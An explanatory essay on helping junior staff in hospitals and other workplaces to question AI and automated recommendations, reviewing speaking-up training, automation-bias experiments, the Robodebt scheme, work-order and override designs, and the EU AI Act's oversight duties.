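The best-known hospital formula for speaking up is CUS, which stands for "concerned, uncomfortable, safety issue". The speaker states a concern, then explains why they are uncomfortable, and, if the conflict continues, calls it a safety issue and explains how it affects safety. AHRQ compares the three phrases to the words "danger" and "warning" on a sign. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* advises that everyone in the organisation should recognise the terms, since a surgeon who doesn't know the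 formula may not realise that "I'm uncomfortable" is a warning.

### An objection to advice that a consultant has endorsed

In this invented case, a junior doctor might use these tools to challenge an AI recommendation. A hospital's AI system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a woman who may have a clot in her lung. The consultant has agreed and told the junior doctor to start the drug. The junior doctor knows from a nurse's note that the patient fell during the night and hit her head.

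She first asks, "Does the system take the patient's fall last night into account?" The consultant says that it accounts for bleeding risk. "I'm concerned that it's missing the fall," she says. "It's only in the nursing notes, and the system doesn't read those." The consultant answers that the system has been right all month and that a clot could kill the patient while they talk.

That was her first challenge. Her second is, "I'm uncomfortable starting it before she's had a head scan. If she's bleeding, this will make it worse." The consultant tells her to get on with it. "Then I think this is a safety issue," she says. "I'm going to hold the dose, ask for an urgent scan and ring the on-call haematologist. I'll tell the nurse as well, so that everyone knows why we're waiting."

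She blames a gap in the system's information rather than the consultant's trust in it, which lets him change his mind without losing face. She also asks for a scan, which is a smaller concession than abandoning the treatment. But the script would have been little use to her if she hadn't known that the patient had fallen and that the system could not have had that information. A colleague who only felt that the dose was high would have had nothing to add after the consultant's first answer.

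The consultant can also hear the phrases and still disagree. In a practice script from the Minnesota Hospital Association, a surgeon voices concern about a patient's falling blood pressure, and the anaesthesiologist replies, "I know my job and its fine." The surgeon has to use all three phrases and ask for another anaesthesiologist. A first-year doctor has less authority than a surgeon, so she will also need a haematologist she can reach by phone.

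### Attitudes and behaviour

People generally like the training. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in aviation and found that trainees reacted well, learned more and behaved more as the courses intended. A follow-up, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), reviewed 28 more accounts, including some from medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed.

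Many hospital evaluations measure only what staff report about themselves. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, a review of a decade of research, includes a typical result in which staff of a children's heart unit thought they had become more likely to raise concerns with the leader of a resuscitation. In *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) describe a hospital course after which 78% of participants believed they were better able to question people in authority. The participants knew what the course was for, and nobody in authority was in front of them when they answered.

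Such answers are a poor guide to behaviour. O'Connor and colleagues, in a study from the same review, showed interns videos of senior physicians describing their own struggles to be assertive. Trained interns were more positive about speaking up to seniors than untrained interns, but they did no better in exercises with actors playing patients. Chen, Wu and Kang (2023), who pooled 11 studies in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*, instead found that training improved nurses' speaking-up behaviour without significantly changing their attitudes or confidence. One possible reason is that a set phrase helps people to object while they are still nervous. If so, a hospital that judges its course by a confidence survey could drop effective training.

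*Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) reports the trial most relevant to juniors. Some anaesthesia residents learned how to challenge a supervisor's decision, while others received general teamwork training. The first group performed better in a simulated emergency. Because both groups received training, the advantage probably came from practising the challenge itself and not just from attending a course.

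*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 anaesthesiologists in Boston. About half took it before a simulated operation and the rest afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each gave them a reason to object. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three cases. The participants were fully qualified, so the result is weak evidence about juniors, and a trial this small could miss a modest effect. Still, it is a fair test of the kind of short course a busy employer is likely to buy. Chen and colleagues also concluded that training needs adequate time, a clear structure and more than one teaching method.

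Rank does not explain all the silence in that trial. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only a quarter of the participants challenged a fellow anaesthesiologist, who was their peer. Participants were also less likely to challenge the nurse, as in an earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, which taught the two-challenge rule and did find an improvement. A nurse has less power than an anaesthesiologist, so participants were not holding back out of fear of her rank. When the Boston team asked what had stopped people, the five most common answers included uncertainty about the problem, respect for experience and fear of repercussions. Practice at speaking firmly won't do much for people who are unsure what they have seen.

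### Accidents and injuries

Nobody has shown convincingly that the training makes people safer. Both aviation reviews looked for an effect on safety and could not establish one. There may still be one, but it would be hard to detect. Serious accidents are so rare that even a large improvement would take years to appear in the figures, and aircraft and air traffic control were improving over the same decades. Whatever the cause, training has not removed the pattern that worried investigators. In serious incidents from 2000 to 2020, the captain was still usually flying while the co-pilot monitored, as in the NTSB's 1994 review.

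Few evaluations of training in hospitals count injuries, even though hospitals have more of them to count. Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022) began their review of courses for nurses by noting that there was little evidence that the courses changed behaviour or improved patient safety. A maternity department in Hong Kong ran crew resource management training in three phases over about ten years. Its evaluation, *Transformation of Teamwork and Leadership into Obstetric Safety Culture*, reports better attitudes and behaviour, but leaves staff turnover and harm to mothers for later research.

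Incident reports alone can't show whether training worked, because the same change can mean opposite things. Near misses and serious events that needed investigation fell markedly after the course that 78% said left them better able to question authority. In another programme that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, staff reported more concerns about unprofessional behaviour over three years, and that was also counted as success. But reported near misses could fall because care became safer or because staff reported fewer of them, and complaints could rise because conduct worsened or because staff were less afraid to complain. To interpret either change, the hospital would need a separate count of the incidents that occurred.

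### Leaders who ask for objections

Teaching juniors to object puts the burden on the people with least power. The alternative is to change what their superiors do. For *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 American and Canadian neonatal intensive care units about leader inclusiveness, their term for words and actions by leaders that invite and appreciate others' contributions. Staff in higher-status professions generally felt safer speaking up, but this gap was smaller where leaders were more inclusive. Staff who felt safer were also more involved in improving their unit's care.

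This supports the idea that a senior doctor can flatten the authority gradient without giving up authority. But the researchers surveyed people at work and did not assign leaders to behave differently. Confident, outspoken teams may encourage their leaders to behave better, and staff who feel safe may rate their boss more kindly. The survey also measured how people felt and whether they took part in improvement work, so it cannot show how many would have contradicted a leader about a particular baby.

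Experiments on leaders' behaviour have had mixed results. Sayre and colleagues showed nurses videos in which senior staff said they expected and supported speaking up, then had the nurses write their own plans for doing it. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that these nurses' scores for speaking up rose significantly, while a comparison group's did not. The scores came from surveys and the nurses' own lists of what they had done. In the earlier blood-transfusion experiment, most trainees obeyed even in a less hierarchical team.

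Leaders can also easily undo an invitation to speak up. Dufresne studied anaesthesia teams' discussions after a simulated emergency. Teams felt less safe when the discussion leader made negative judgements, or gave opinions alongside questions in the first ten minutes. A head of department who explains why she bought a new AI tool and then asks what people think of it may also make staff less willing to object.

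When the advice comes from an AI, an invitation to object would probably work better as a specific question, such as "What does this patient have that the system can't see?", than as "Any objections?" The specific question gives junior staff something to look for and implies that there may be an answer, while the general one leaves them to volunteer a disagreement. None of these studies tested that question or any other way of asking for objections to a machine's advice.

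### A second person watching the same machine

All of this training assumes that someone has noticed a problem. In Skitka's simulator, where students followed a fallible automated aid, she and her colleagues tested whether a second person would notice what the first had missed. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

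The second person made no significant difference. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

By a rough calculation, pairs should have done much better. Missing 1.85 events out of six is about 31%. If two people watched independently, each missed 31%, and either would alert the other, both would miss an event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). Pairs would then have missed about 0.6 events, a third as many as people on their own. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size.

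Fear of rank is an unlikely explanation, because the students drew their roles at random and had no careers at stake. The co-pilots may have been too busy with their sums, or each student may have left the checking to the other, as people often do in groups. The aid could also have drawn both students' attention to the same things. A hospital that adds a second junior to check an AI's output may therefore gain much less than it expects, even if the two juniors get on well and speak freely.

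The researchers also varied the training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and how this leads to omission and commission errors.

Published summaries differ on which errors this last kind of training reduced. A 1998 conference abstract reports fewer omission errors, but the 2000 journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports fewer commission errors. Skitka's full report to NASA contains the figures and matches the article.

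| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learned about automation bias | 2.59 |

The fall from 3.84 to 2.59 is about a third. Training had no significant effect on omission errors. A wrong instruction gives a trained person something to be suspicious of, but nothing prompts them when the aid misses an event. Neither telling people to check nor displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction made a significant difference on its own. Even the best-trained group followed more than two in five wrong instructions, and they did so soon after the lesson, so the effect at work months later could be weaker.

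The participants were students using an older kind of automation. In a companion study, professional pilots in two-person crews also made these errors, but that study didn't include pilots flying alone for comparison.

### Treating the machine as a crew member

Shively and colleagues propose extending crew resource management to the automation itself. They argue that airlines once had trouble using all the information each crew member had, and now have the same problem with machines.

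The first is two-way communication. Suppose a passenger falls ill and the aircraft has to divert. The automation can compare fuel and weather for the nearby airports, but the pilot may know which city has a suitable hospital. At present the pilot often has no way to enter this information. In the proposed design, the pilot could enter it, propose an airport and have the system estimate the risk, fuel and arrival time. The system would also have to show its level of confidence, the alternatives it had compared and the reasons for its recommendation.

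The second part is a "working agreement", which sets out in advance who does what and under what conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, then prompt the pilot before continuing. The agreement could also specify when the automation should interrupt, so that it doesn't propose a new route every time the wind shifts.

Much of this would help a junior who doubts an AI recommendation. The doctor in the invented case could have entered the patient's fall into the system and seen whether the recommendation changed, which would have been easier than arguing with her consultant. If the system had listed the information it used, she could have seen that it didn't use nursing notes, rather than having to know this from experience.

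But Shively and colleagues mostly treat the human as the captain and the machine as the subordinate. They assume that automation will not be afraid to speak up, and ask how to make sure the pilot listens. A junior employee is often in the opposite position, because a manager already supports the machine's recommendation. Better communication between the employee and the machine leaves the manager out. The paper is also a proposal, with no experiment to show that crews trained this way catch more of the automation's errors.

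### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when staff do notice an automated system's error and object. From 2015 to 2019, the country's welfare agency used a simple automated calculation, not AI, to claim back benefits it believed it had overpaid.

The agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no other evidence, it could spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would treat this as A$500 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and send them a debt notice for payments they had been entitled to. The law based entitlement on what people actually earned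 in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt.

Staff could see that the scheme was producing false debts. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, told the Royal Commission that investigated it that she had tried to warn her superiors. In early 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. By the measures in this section, she did everything right. She understood the error, trusted her judgement, stated the problem plainly and went up the chain of command. The scheme, which raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, continued for more than two years after her letter.

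The Commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also shows that warnings came from government lawyers as well as junior staff. The lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention this. The Commission blamed a rushed design, a lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal, and public servants who were too anxious to deliver the savings ministers wanted.

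Assertiveness training would have added little to what Taylor did. Jones (2021) writes that acting on a concern takes "hearer courage", and that researchers have paid far less attention to people who receive concerns than to those who raise them. Anyone senior who accepted that the averages were wrong would have had to tell ministers that the promised savings did not exist. Training might have made such a person listen more politely, but it would not have changed what they stood to lose by agreeing. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, the same month it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful.

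## Changing the order of work and the right to overrule

Training in speaking up helps people who already have an objection. An employer can also change the work so that juniors form their own view more often and risk less by acting on it. It can ask for their judgement before showing them the AI's, let them override the AI without permission, or change when the AI gives advice and whose position it supports. Researchers have tested some of these changes quite well, but others are little more than proposals.

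### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A junior who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't adopt the AI's without noticing any difference. This addresses two competing explanations for deference, that the AI seems too advanced to question and that people don't check its advice, because juniors have to examine the case before seeing any advice. It does little at first about lack of knowledge, since a beginner who misreads scans will still do so before seeing the AI's answer, but it does make beginners practise.

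Some medical teachers use a version of this called DEFT-AI. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) describes the method for doctors who supervise trainees. Abdulnour and colleagues fear that trainees who hand their reasoning to an AI will lose skills, never acquire them, or learn the AI's errors as habits. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers.

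The letters stand for the steps of a short conversation, which Hill describes in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*. Suppose a trainee brings her supervisor an AI's list of possible causes for a patient's breathlessness. Under "diagnosis", the supervisor asks what she thinks is wrong and what she typed into the system. Under "evidence", he asks what supports and contradicts her view, and whether she read the sources the AI cited. Under "feedback", he gets her to work out where her reasoning differed from the AI's and which was right. "Teaching" covers the medicine and the use of AI, and the last step, "AI recommendation", is guidance on using AI tools safely.

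Accounts of DEFT-AI differ on when the trainee should give her own view. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes trainees stating their reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation. Hill's questions suit a trainee who has already seen it. The timing matters because someone who knows the AI's answer can easily construct reasoning that leads to it.

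Experiments have tested the order of work without the conversation. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 members of the public in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A supposed AI assessed the first two correctly and the third wrongly. About half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest judged it afterwards. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment.

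Most of that advantage disappeared when the group that had judged first was shown the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it. At that step, only 43.2% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group simply adopted the AI's answer (25 of the 150). Another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which the evidence did not support either.

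Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the advice and 32 afterwards. An employer that keeps only the final answer would have no record of many correct doubts. If it also kept the first answer and sent disagreements to a senior, as in the earlier calculation, the senior could act on those doubts.

Professionals stick to their first answers more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years in the job checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

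Radiologists who saw the AI's flag on a finding at once agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. Judging first made them less likely to agree both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The two groups' overall accuracy was almost identical, at 91% and 90%, while the AI alone scored 94%. Radiologists who had judged first revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI differed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. That would be a serious drawback for juniors, who may need a colleague most in those cases.

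Studies of physicians conflict. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed most accurately when they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, and they were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They had processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. This is the best evidence that judging first can make people's objections better, not just more frequent.

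*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 American physicians, including trainees, found no such advantage. On difficult written cases, the physicians scored 85% when they could use the AI from the start and 82% when they consulted it after answering, a difference that could be due to chance. With ordinary reference sources they scored 75%. Those who used the AI from the start did about nine percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The AI alone scored 87%, so the physicians who saw its advice early were mostly seeing good advice.

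In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. Judging from the transcripts, it did not always do so, and its "independent" analysis reflected what the physician had written. An AI that has read the junior's answer may repeat it, and the junior will then take the repetition for confirmation. The system should therefore produce its recommendation without access to the junior's answer.

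People with a reputation to defend may also react badly to being contradicted. *The Devil's Advocate* reports an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Deciding before they saw the AI's advice helped them in cases of medium difficulty but could make them less accurate in hard ones, because they resisted advice that challenged their professional identity. Juniors might resist less because they have less of a reputation to protect, but the experiment didn't include juniors.

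Judging first adds little time. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time between their groups. In the physicians' trial, consulting the AI second took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), which could be chance. The difference was about a minute and a half when the researchers left out people who had not followed the instructions.

Other ways of forcing people to think do take longer. Fogliato and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which users had to ask for the AI's advice or wait while it loaded. These obstacles made people rely on the AI less and perform better, but slowed them down. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes a more demanding exercise, in which trainees use the patient's history to justify keeping or striking out each diagnosis on an AI's list. Nobody has tested it, but it requires much more of trainees than the word "Verify"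 on a screen, which made no difference in Skitka's simulator.

### Overriding without asking first

None of this would have helped Melissa Beebe, who had already judged that the sepsis alert was wrong but drew the blood anyway. If rules and penalties cause deference, staff need permission to act on their judgement. One proposal would let them override or pause a recommendation without approval, as long as they record why. Someone would later review the decisions, looking as closely at wrong recommendations that staff followed as at overrides that turned out to be wrong.

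Reviewing only the bad overrides makes a good junior look worse than a passive one. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and the junior would have been right in seven of those ten. A junior who follows every recommendation lets all ten errors through. Another junior overrides ten times, only where she has a strong reason, and prevents six errors but causes four, which leaves eight errors instead of ten. But a manager who examines only wrong overrides will find four mistakes by her and none by her colleague.

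Reviewing both kinds of error equally closely doesn't mean punishing them equally. In the earlier example of the frightened nurse, where a wrong override did four times as much harm as needless compliance, the threat of punishment raised her threshold for overriding from 80% to 95%. Suppose her hospital now added the same punishment, worth 15 units, for wrongly following an alert. The formula gives:

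(4 + 15) / (4 + 15 + 1 + 15) = 19 / 35, or about 54%

She would now override too readily, because she would fear following the alert almost as much as refusing it. She would return to 80% only if the penalties had the same four-to-one ratio as the harms. It is simpler not to punish honest mistakes of either kind and to use the review to find out what went wrong.

The log has to include recommendations that staff followed, or nobody will find the errors they accepted. A useful entry would record the junior's first judgement, the AI's recommendation, the action taken, the reason for any override and, later, what happened to the patient or the loan. Reviewers could then check a random sample. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* similarly proposes that supervisors review trainees' AI logs, along with regular audits and an emergency procedure for overriding harmful recommendations.

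Nobody appears to have tested overrides without penalty and even-handed review together. The experiment on managers' bonuses gives a reason to expect some benefit, since penalties for overriding made decisions worse there. But a log can create new pressure, like the review that led people in Almog's experiment to reject good advice. If staff think the reviewer is counting overrides, they may start to decide when to override based on how the count will look.

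When waiting does little harm, a right to pause is easier to defend than a right to override. A loan officer can hold an application until the afternoon, but a nurse who pauses treatment for real sepsis may harm the patient by delaying it for hours. For urgent decisions, it would be safer to start the low-risk treatments, question the dangerous ones, and have a named senior on call to settle the matter quickly.

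### Sepsis Watch

A hospital can also avoid some of these conflicts by deciding with its staff what an alert will require of them. Duke University's health system did this with Sepsis Watch, which its emergency department began using in November 2018. Hao (2023) reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that the tool scores patients' sepsis risk every hour. Nurses from the rapid response team, who already monitored patients across the hospital, watch the scores on a tablet. When the app flags a patient as high risk, the nurse calls the attending physician in the emergency department, and treatment follows if a doctor confirms the diagnosis.

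This reversed the usual chain of command, because nurses now called senior doctors they had often never met to tell them which patients to look at. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" The head nurses held pizza parties to build trust in the tool and worked out how to make the calls less awkward, for example by making one call a day about several patients, when the doctors were least busy. The project's leaders, who were Duke clinicians rather than outside technologists, sought comments from nurses, doctors and other staff at every level during development.

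At Duke, an alert starts a conversation between two people who can both contribute to the decision, whereas at Beebe's hospital, by her account, an alert started a procedure that she needed permission to stop. Duke's arrangement also gave nurses a recognised reason to call a senior doctor, which might make it easier for them to mention that a flagged patient has leukaemia or failing kidneys. But some of the concessions to rank had drawbacks. A single daily call spares the physicians interruptions, but it makes poor use of a score that is updated every hour.

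The evidence that Sepsis Watch saved lives is weak. Hao writes that it "dramatically reduced" deaths from sepsis, but she relies on the impressions of Duke's managers and clinicians. A trial was still under way when she wrote. She also does not report how often nurses or physicians rejected a flag. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied the project for two years with Elizabeth Anne Watkins, credits its success partly to the staff's involvement and partly to Duke having built the tool for one department. A hospital that buys a finished product can also involve its staff, but it can less easily get a tool suited to a particular department.

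### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

If juniors follow wrong recommendations because they can't tell which ones are wrong, the AI could withhold those it is least likely to get right. A simple example shows the possible gain. Suppose that an AI makes ten errors in 100 cases, and that six of them are among the 15 cases where it is least certain. If it gives no advice on those 15, a junior who follows the rest will make only four errors on them. But the junior, who is right 70% of the time, will get about 4.5 of the other 15 wrong, for a total of 8.5. If a senior who is right 95% of the time takes those 15 cases instead, the total falls to about five. Most of the benefit comes from passing the uncertain cases to someone more skilled. (Both totals are optimistic, because the cases that trouble the AI are probably harder for people too.)

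Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They picked an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI gave advice every time. The other group had read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

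| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| All others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the less confident participants could be due to chance. Withholding some advice seems mainly to have kept the confident ones from tiring of it. They rated weighing the AI's advice against their own judgement as less of a burden when the AI sometimes gave none (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6 when it always did). Wolczynski and colleagues found that when confident participants' first answers were wrong, they accepted less advice as the session went on if the AI always gave it, but not if it sometimes withheld it.

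This result is less encouraging for juniors than it first appears. The benefit went to people who believed they were experts, regardless of their actual accuracy, and their problem was rejecting good advice. Juniors are probably more like the participants who didn't see themselves as experts, although nobody measured rank. The advice was also always correct, and the computer withheld it at random. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can stay silent without losing most users' trust, but it doesn't show that silence protects anyone from the AI's errors.

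Withholding low-confidence advice also does not prevent high-confidence errors, like the wrong diagnosis in Rainey's experiment with radiographers. Juniors might question such errors even less if they had learned that the system gives advice only when its confidence is high.

### An AI that argues the junior's side

An AI could instead put the case against the majority, so that the junior doesn't have to do it alone. This is aimed at fear of rank more than at the other explanations. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried it with 96 people in South Korea, whom they divided into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The roles were random, but the seniors could award a bonus, and the juniors knew that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. (In the end everyone received the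 same amount.)

The groups chatted online for 20 minutes to choose a team leader or a contractor. Their instructions pushed the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. Every group held one discussion without AI and one in which an AI posted its own gentle counterarguments, mostly as questions, after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about these messages, so they could not tell that any of the AI's points came from the junior.

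| Juniors' average ratings, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for juniors but did not make them feel safer. One junior said that she no longer felt like the only one who stood out. The private channel, which should have protected juniors completely, made them feel less safe. Seniors often ignored the AI ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and a junior who had written the message watched her idea get passed over without being able to defend it.

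Juniors also feared losing authorship of their ideas. One complained that the AI had put his point too formally and that he "would have said it differently". Another asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. Speaking through an AI protects juniors from blame, but they also give up credit for good objections, and people with little standing need that credit more than most. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender edit and approve the wording and choose when to post it.

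With 12 juniors in each AI condition, the exact ratings are uncertain. Groups also still sided with the seniors about 80% of the time. More importantly, nobody was judging an AI's recommendation, and the junior's view differed from the seniors' but was no more correct. The study is about how it feels to disagree, so it can't show whether groups would catch more errors. It does suggest that an employer should use an AI to raise questions such as "What would have to be true for this recommendation to be wrong?" and leave juniors to make their own objections under their own names.

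### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these measures mandatory for "high-risk" systems, which include many that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or prioritise emergency patients. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

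Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to be dangerous, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers before introducing such a system in their workplace.

The important word for juniors is "authority". An employer that named a nurse as the overseer of an alert system, but made her get permission to reject an alert, would have trouble showing that she had authority. However, the employer can name a head of department instead, and the Act does not give everyone who receives a recommendation the right to overrule it. Neither article forbids an employer from disciplining someone for a wrong override. Nor does either article set the order of work, so a system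 can comply even if it always shows its answer first.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. The new dates, reported by the National Law Review that July, are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

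American states offer nurses less specific protection. A 2021 California bill, AB 858, came closest to what Beebe would have needed, but it did not become law. It would have let workers who care directly for patients override health technology when their professional judgement required it, and barred employers from retaliating. California later passed SB 1120, which stops health insurers from leaving decisions about medical necessity to an algorithm alone but does not cover nurses at the bedside.

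Texas has an older rule that could help, though it wasn't written with AI in mind. Under its "safe harbor" procedure, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would breach her duty to a patient can ask for a review by other nurses, and her employer may not punish her for asking. The protection applies whether the instruction came from a physician or an algorithm, but she has to know about the procedure and invoke it in time.

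### More dissent or better dissent

One objection to all these measures is that more overriding may lead to worse decisions, as it did for most of the bail judges. A measure improves the quality of dissent only if it makes people reject more of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting too much of its correct advice. How much correct advice they can reject before decisions get worse depends on how often the AI is right.

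The veterinary study shows how demanding this test is. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its advice at once. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time instead of 96%. If a is the AI's accuracy, the net gain from judging first, in percentage points, is:

4(1 − a) − 2a = 4 − 6a

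Judging first increases the number of correct answers only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, judging first would lose 1.4 correct answers in every 100. The four-point and two-point differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the exact break-even point is unreliable. But a small increase in wrongly rejected advice can outweigh a larger increase in errors caught, because a good AI gives far more right advice than wrong.

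Having staff judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation therefore guarantees more disagreement, but not better decisions. It improved quality in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, where physicians thought harder about both the case and the AI's reasons. It should also improve quality where a more skilled person settles the disagreements, because the first judgement then only has to prompt a second look, not decide the case.

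Staff object more often when they have a right to override, but whether their objections improve decisions depends on what they know that the system doesn't. The child-protection workers had other information about the family, while a junior who sees only the same scan as the system has less to add. Requiring a written reason might discourage overrides based on a vague feeling, and reviewing the results might teach juniors which of their doubts to trust, but neither effect has been tested. The legal duties also give some people authority without making them right more often.

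An AI that withholds advice when its confidence is low leaves people with fewer errors to catch. The AI that posted counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, but there is no evidence that it led them to raise more or better objections.

An employer that introduces any of these measures could plant errors among correct recommendations, as in the test described earlier, and count objections to both to see whether juniors are objecting more accurately or only more often. If they challenge 20% more of both the wrong and the right recommendations, they have become more willing to object but no better at knowing when to.
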